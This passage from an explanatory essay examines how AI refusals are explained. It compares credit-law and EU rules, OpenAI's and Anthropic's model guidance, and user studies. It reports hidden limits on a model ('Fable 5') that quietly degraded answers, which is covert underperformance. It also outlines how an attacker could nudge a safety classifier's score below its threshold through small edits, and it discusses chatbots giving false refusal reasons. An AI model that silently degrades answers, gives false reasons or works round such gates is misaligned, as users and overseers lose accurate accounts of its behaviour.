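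The commentary also covers lenders that assess applications in more than one stage. If an application fails the automated scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in that score. If it passes and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. An equivalent rule for AI systems would prevent a company from letting a chat model explain a refusal that a gate made.

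Identifying the main reasons is harder than it sounds. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant scores 65 points and needs 80:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 55 |
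| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 24 | 23 |

The applicant loses most on length of residence (7 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (15 points) when compared with all applicants. Both factors lowered the score, but a lender that gave only the largest gap would give a different reason depending on the comparison. Similarly, an explanation of why a request failed depends on which successful request we compare it with.

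In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender using complex algorithms for credit decisions can't excuse a vague explanation by pointing to the complexity of its model. The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025. Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* describes a wider withdrawal of credit guidance that month.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, with much the same message. The report may be mistaken, because the number and description are so close to those of the withdrawn circular. A lender shouldn't rely on it without finding the new circular itself.

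The requirement to describe factors actually considered comes from the commentary on Regulation B, so withdrawing either circular doesn't remove it. The CFPB has also amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the changes remove references to discrimination shown by a policy's effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special credit programmes. The law firm thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. If they do, applicants who suspect discrimination will have less use for statistics about outcomes, and the lender's actual reason will matter more to them.

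### Explanation rights in the European Union

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found their credit insufficient. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

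The Court suggested telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is similar to testing a stated reason by changing the details it mentions and checking whether the result changes, except that the company runs the test and reports the answer. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, adds that general principles aren't enough either, because the explanation has to address the individual case.

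The word "actually" means the person must be given the real procedure, not just an acceptable one. But this right, which comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to decisions that a system makes alone, using personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a request for a scanning script probably isn't significant enough. A user would have a better claim if the company banned their account, without review by an employee, because a classifier had labelled several of their requests "cyber".

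The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires services to explain content moderation. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' content must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the law or term it applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Because demotion counts, a platform can't make a post harder to find without telling its author. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 were roughly similar to such a demotion, but they affected answers rather than posts.

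Article 17 probably doesn't apply when a chatbot declines to write a script, because the refusal doesn't remove anything the user stored. It could apply if the company took down a conversation that the user had published on its site.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right applies even if a person made the final decision, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*.

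In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including logging, from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 86, so people have formally had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026.

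People probably cannot use that right yet. The article that defines high-risk systems has been postponed, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then may also be exempt from the Act until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

According to the National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General chatbot use isn't on that list, so Article 86 wouldn't cover a refusal of the network scan, even after all the dates have passed.

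| Rule | What the person must get | Does it reach the refused network scan? |
|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | No individual right, but the agency must defend its decision on the grounds it gave | Not if a private company refused |
| US credit law | The main factors actually considered or scored | No |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | Probably not, though an automated account ban might qualify |
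| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The facts and rule relied on, and any automation | Probably not, unless the company also removed stored content or suspended the account |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

Contracts and consumer law might help in particular cases, but what a user learns about an ordinary refusal depends mostly on the company's own rules.

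### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to disclose

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that refuses should therefore not pretend to have helped. If it can't tell why it refused, being truthful about uncertainty should mean saying so.

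OpenAI's earlier guidance was more specific. The February 2025 version told models to refuse briefly and neutrally, without assuming bad intent, and noted that mentioning the relevant policy could sometimes help. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described that version as covering all the reasons OpenAI's models should refuse. A complete public list helps someone who has been given only a justification, because a refusal that fits nothing on the list must be a mistake by the company's own standard. In October 2026, OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance, which leaves more to the general value of honesty.

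The new Spec also has a section on human oversight, which tells models to make their actions legible and flag signs of misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this instruction in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It may help the people who supervise a model more than it helps the administrator, who needs to know about one refusal.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training. Claude must be open about not helping, but it may keep its reasons to itself when it judges this prudent, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The constitution compares this to a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude must also not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do.

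If an administrator asks for a script that covers a range of addresses and Claude writes one for only a single machine, Claude should say that it has left out the range, but it doesn't have to explain why. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

Under the constitution, Claude's written reasoning should also reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. This is the closest either company comes to requiring a model to give its actual reason, but it is an aim of training, and the experiments with hints suggest it is hard to achieve.

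Both documents are addressed to a model, so neither governs what a gate tells the user. This matters because Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 made answers worse without notice, five months after the company had told Claude not to do that.

### When should a company withhold the reason?

A detailed reason can help an attacker. Suppose the gate returns its score with every refusal, and a malware writer gets 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80. They change a word and get 0.81, so they keep the change. Another edit brings the score to 0.79, and the request goes through. If the gate had returned only "cyber", the first edit would have looked like a failure. The score would also help the administrator, but the company can't easily give it to the administrator without giving it to the attacker.

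The reason for a refusal may also be another party's instruction. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid seeming to predict delays. If a passenger asks about a storm, the chatbot can decline to answer without revealing the instruction. A fuller explanation could also reveal other people's personal data or repeat the dangerous material that caused the refusal.

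Withholding the reason for a refusal hinders honest users more than attackers, which weakens the argument about attackers. Attackers can make thousands of attempts and learn from the refusals alone, whereas an administrator may try twice and give up. Honest users may also be the majority of those refused, as in the invented example, where 198 of the gate's 293 refusals were of harmless requests. Without knowing what triggered the refusal, they can't usefully report the mistake.

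In C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company withholding information about a decision as a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The court also rejected national rules that generally deny access to trade secrets. The Digital Services Act instead makes a narrow exception that lets platforms remove deceptive bulk advertising without explaining why, where the sender is likely to use the explanation to try again. An AI company could combine these approaches by telling most users what triggered the decision, telling suspected attackers only the category, and letting an independent reviewer see the full record when someone appeals.

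None of these arguments supports giving a false reason. If the airline's chatbot says it has no access to weather information when it does, the passenger may waste time looking for a technical fault. The chatbot could protect the same secret by saying it can't discuss the weather here.

### How people react to refusals

People generally dislike refusals without reasons. In two experiments published in 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues showed participants different styles of refusal, some for technical limits and others for policy reasons. Participants found a brief refusal with no reason more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than the alternatives. They generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the model could do.

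A larger study in 2025, by Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. How the model responded mattered far more to them than why the user wanted the information. They preferred partial compliance, in which the model gave general information without the steps needed to act on it. This cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Partial compliance is a modification, so a company that adopts it because users like it also has to tell them what the model left out, and that notice might remove some of the benefit.

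Users may also be satisfied with explanations that contain almost no information. Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that empty explanations of an algorithm's recommendations produced similar levels of trust to real ones. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, ratings of this kind measure whether an explanation is plausible, so a company that chose its refusal messages by user satisfaction could easily end up with messages that please users but explain nothing.

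Users' later behaviour is better evidence of whether a reason helped them. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit, where moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. Users who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. Moderators may have explained removals more often to users who were already more likely to improve, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

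None of these studies compared giving users the true reason for a refusal with giving them a false one. Researchers could do this with a gate that refuses requests based on a trigger they control. They could tell some users what triggered the refusal and give others a plausible reason that played no part in it, then count how many in each group had a harmless request accepted on their next attempt.
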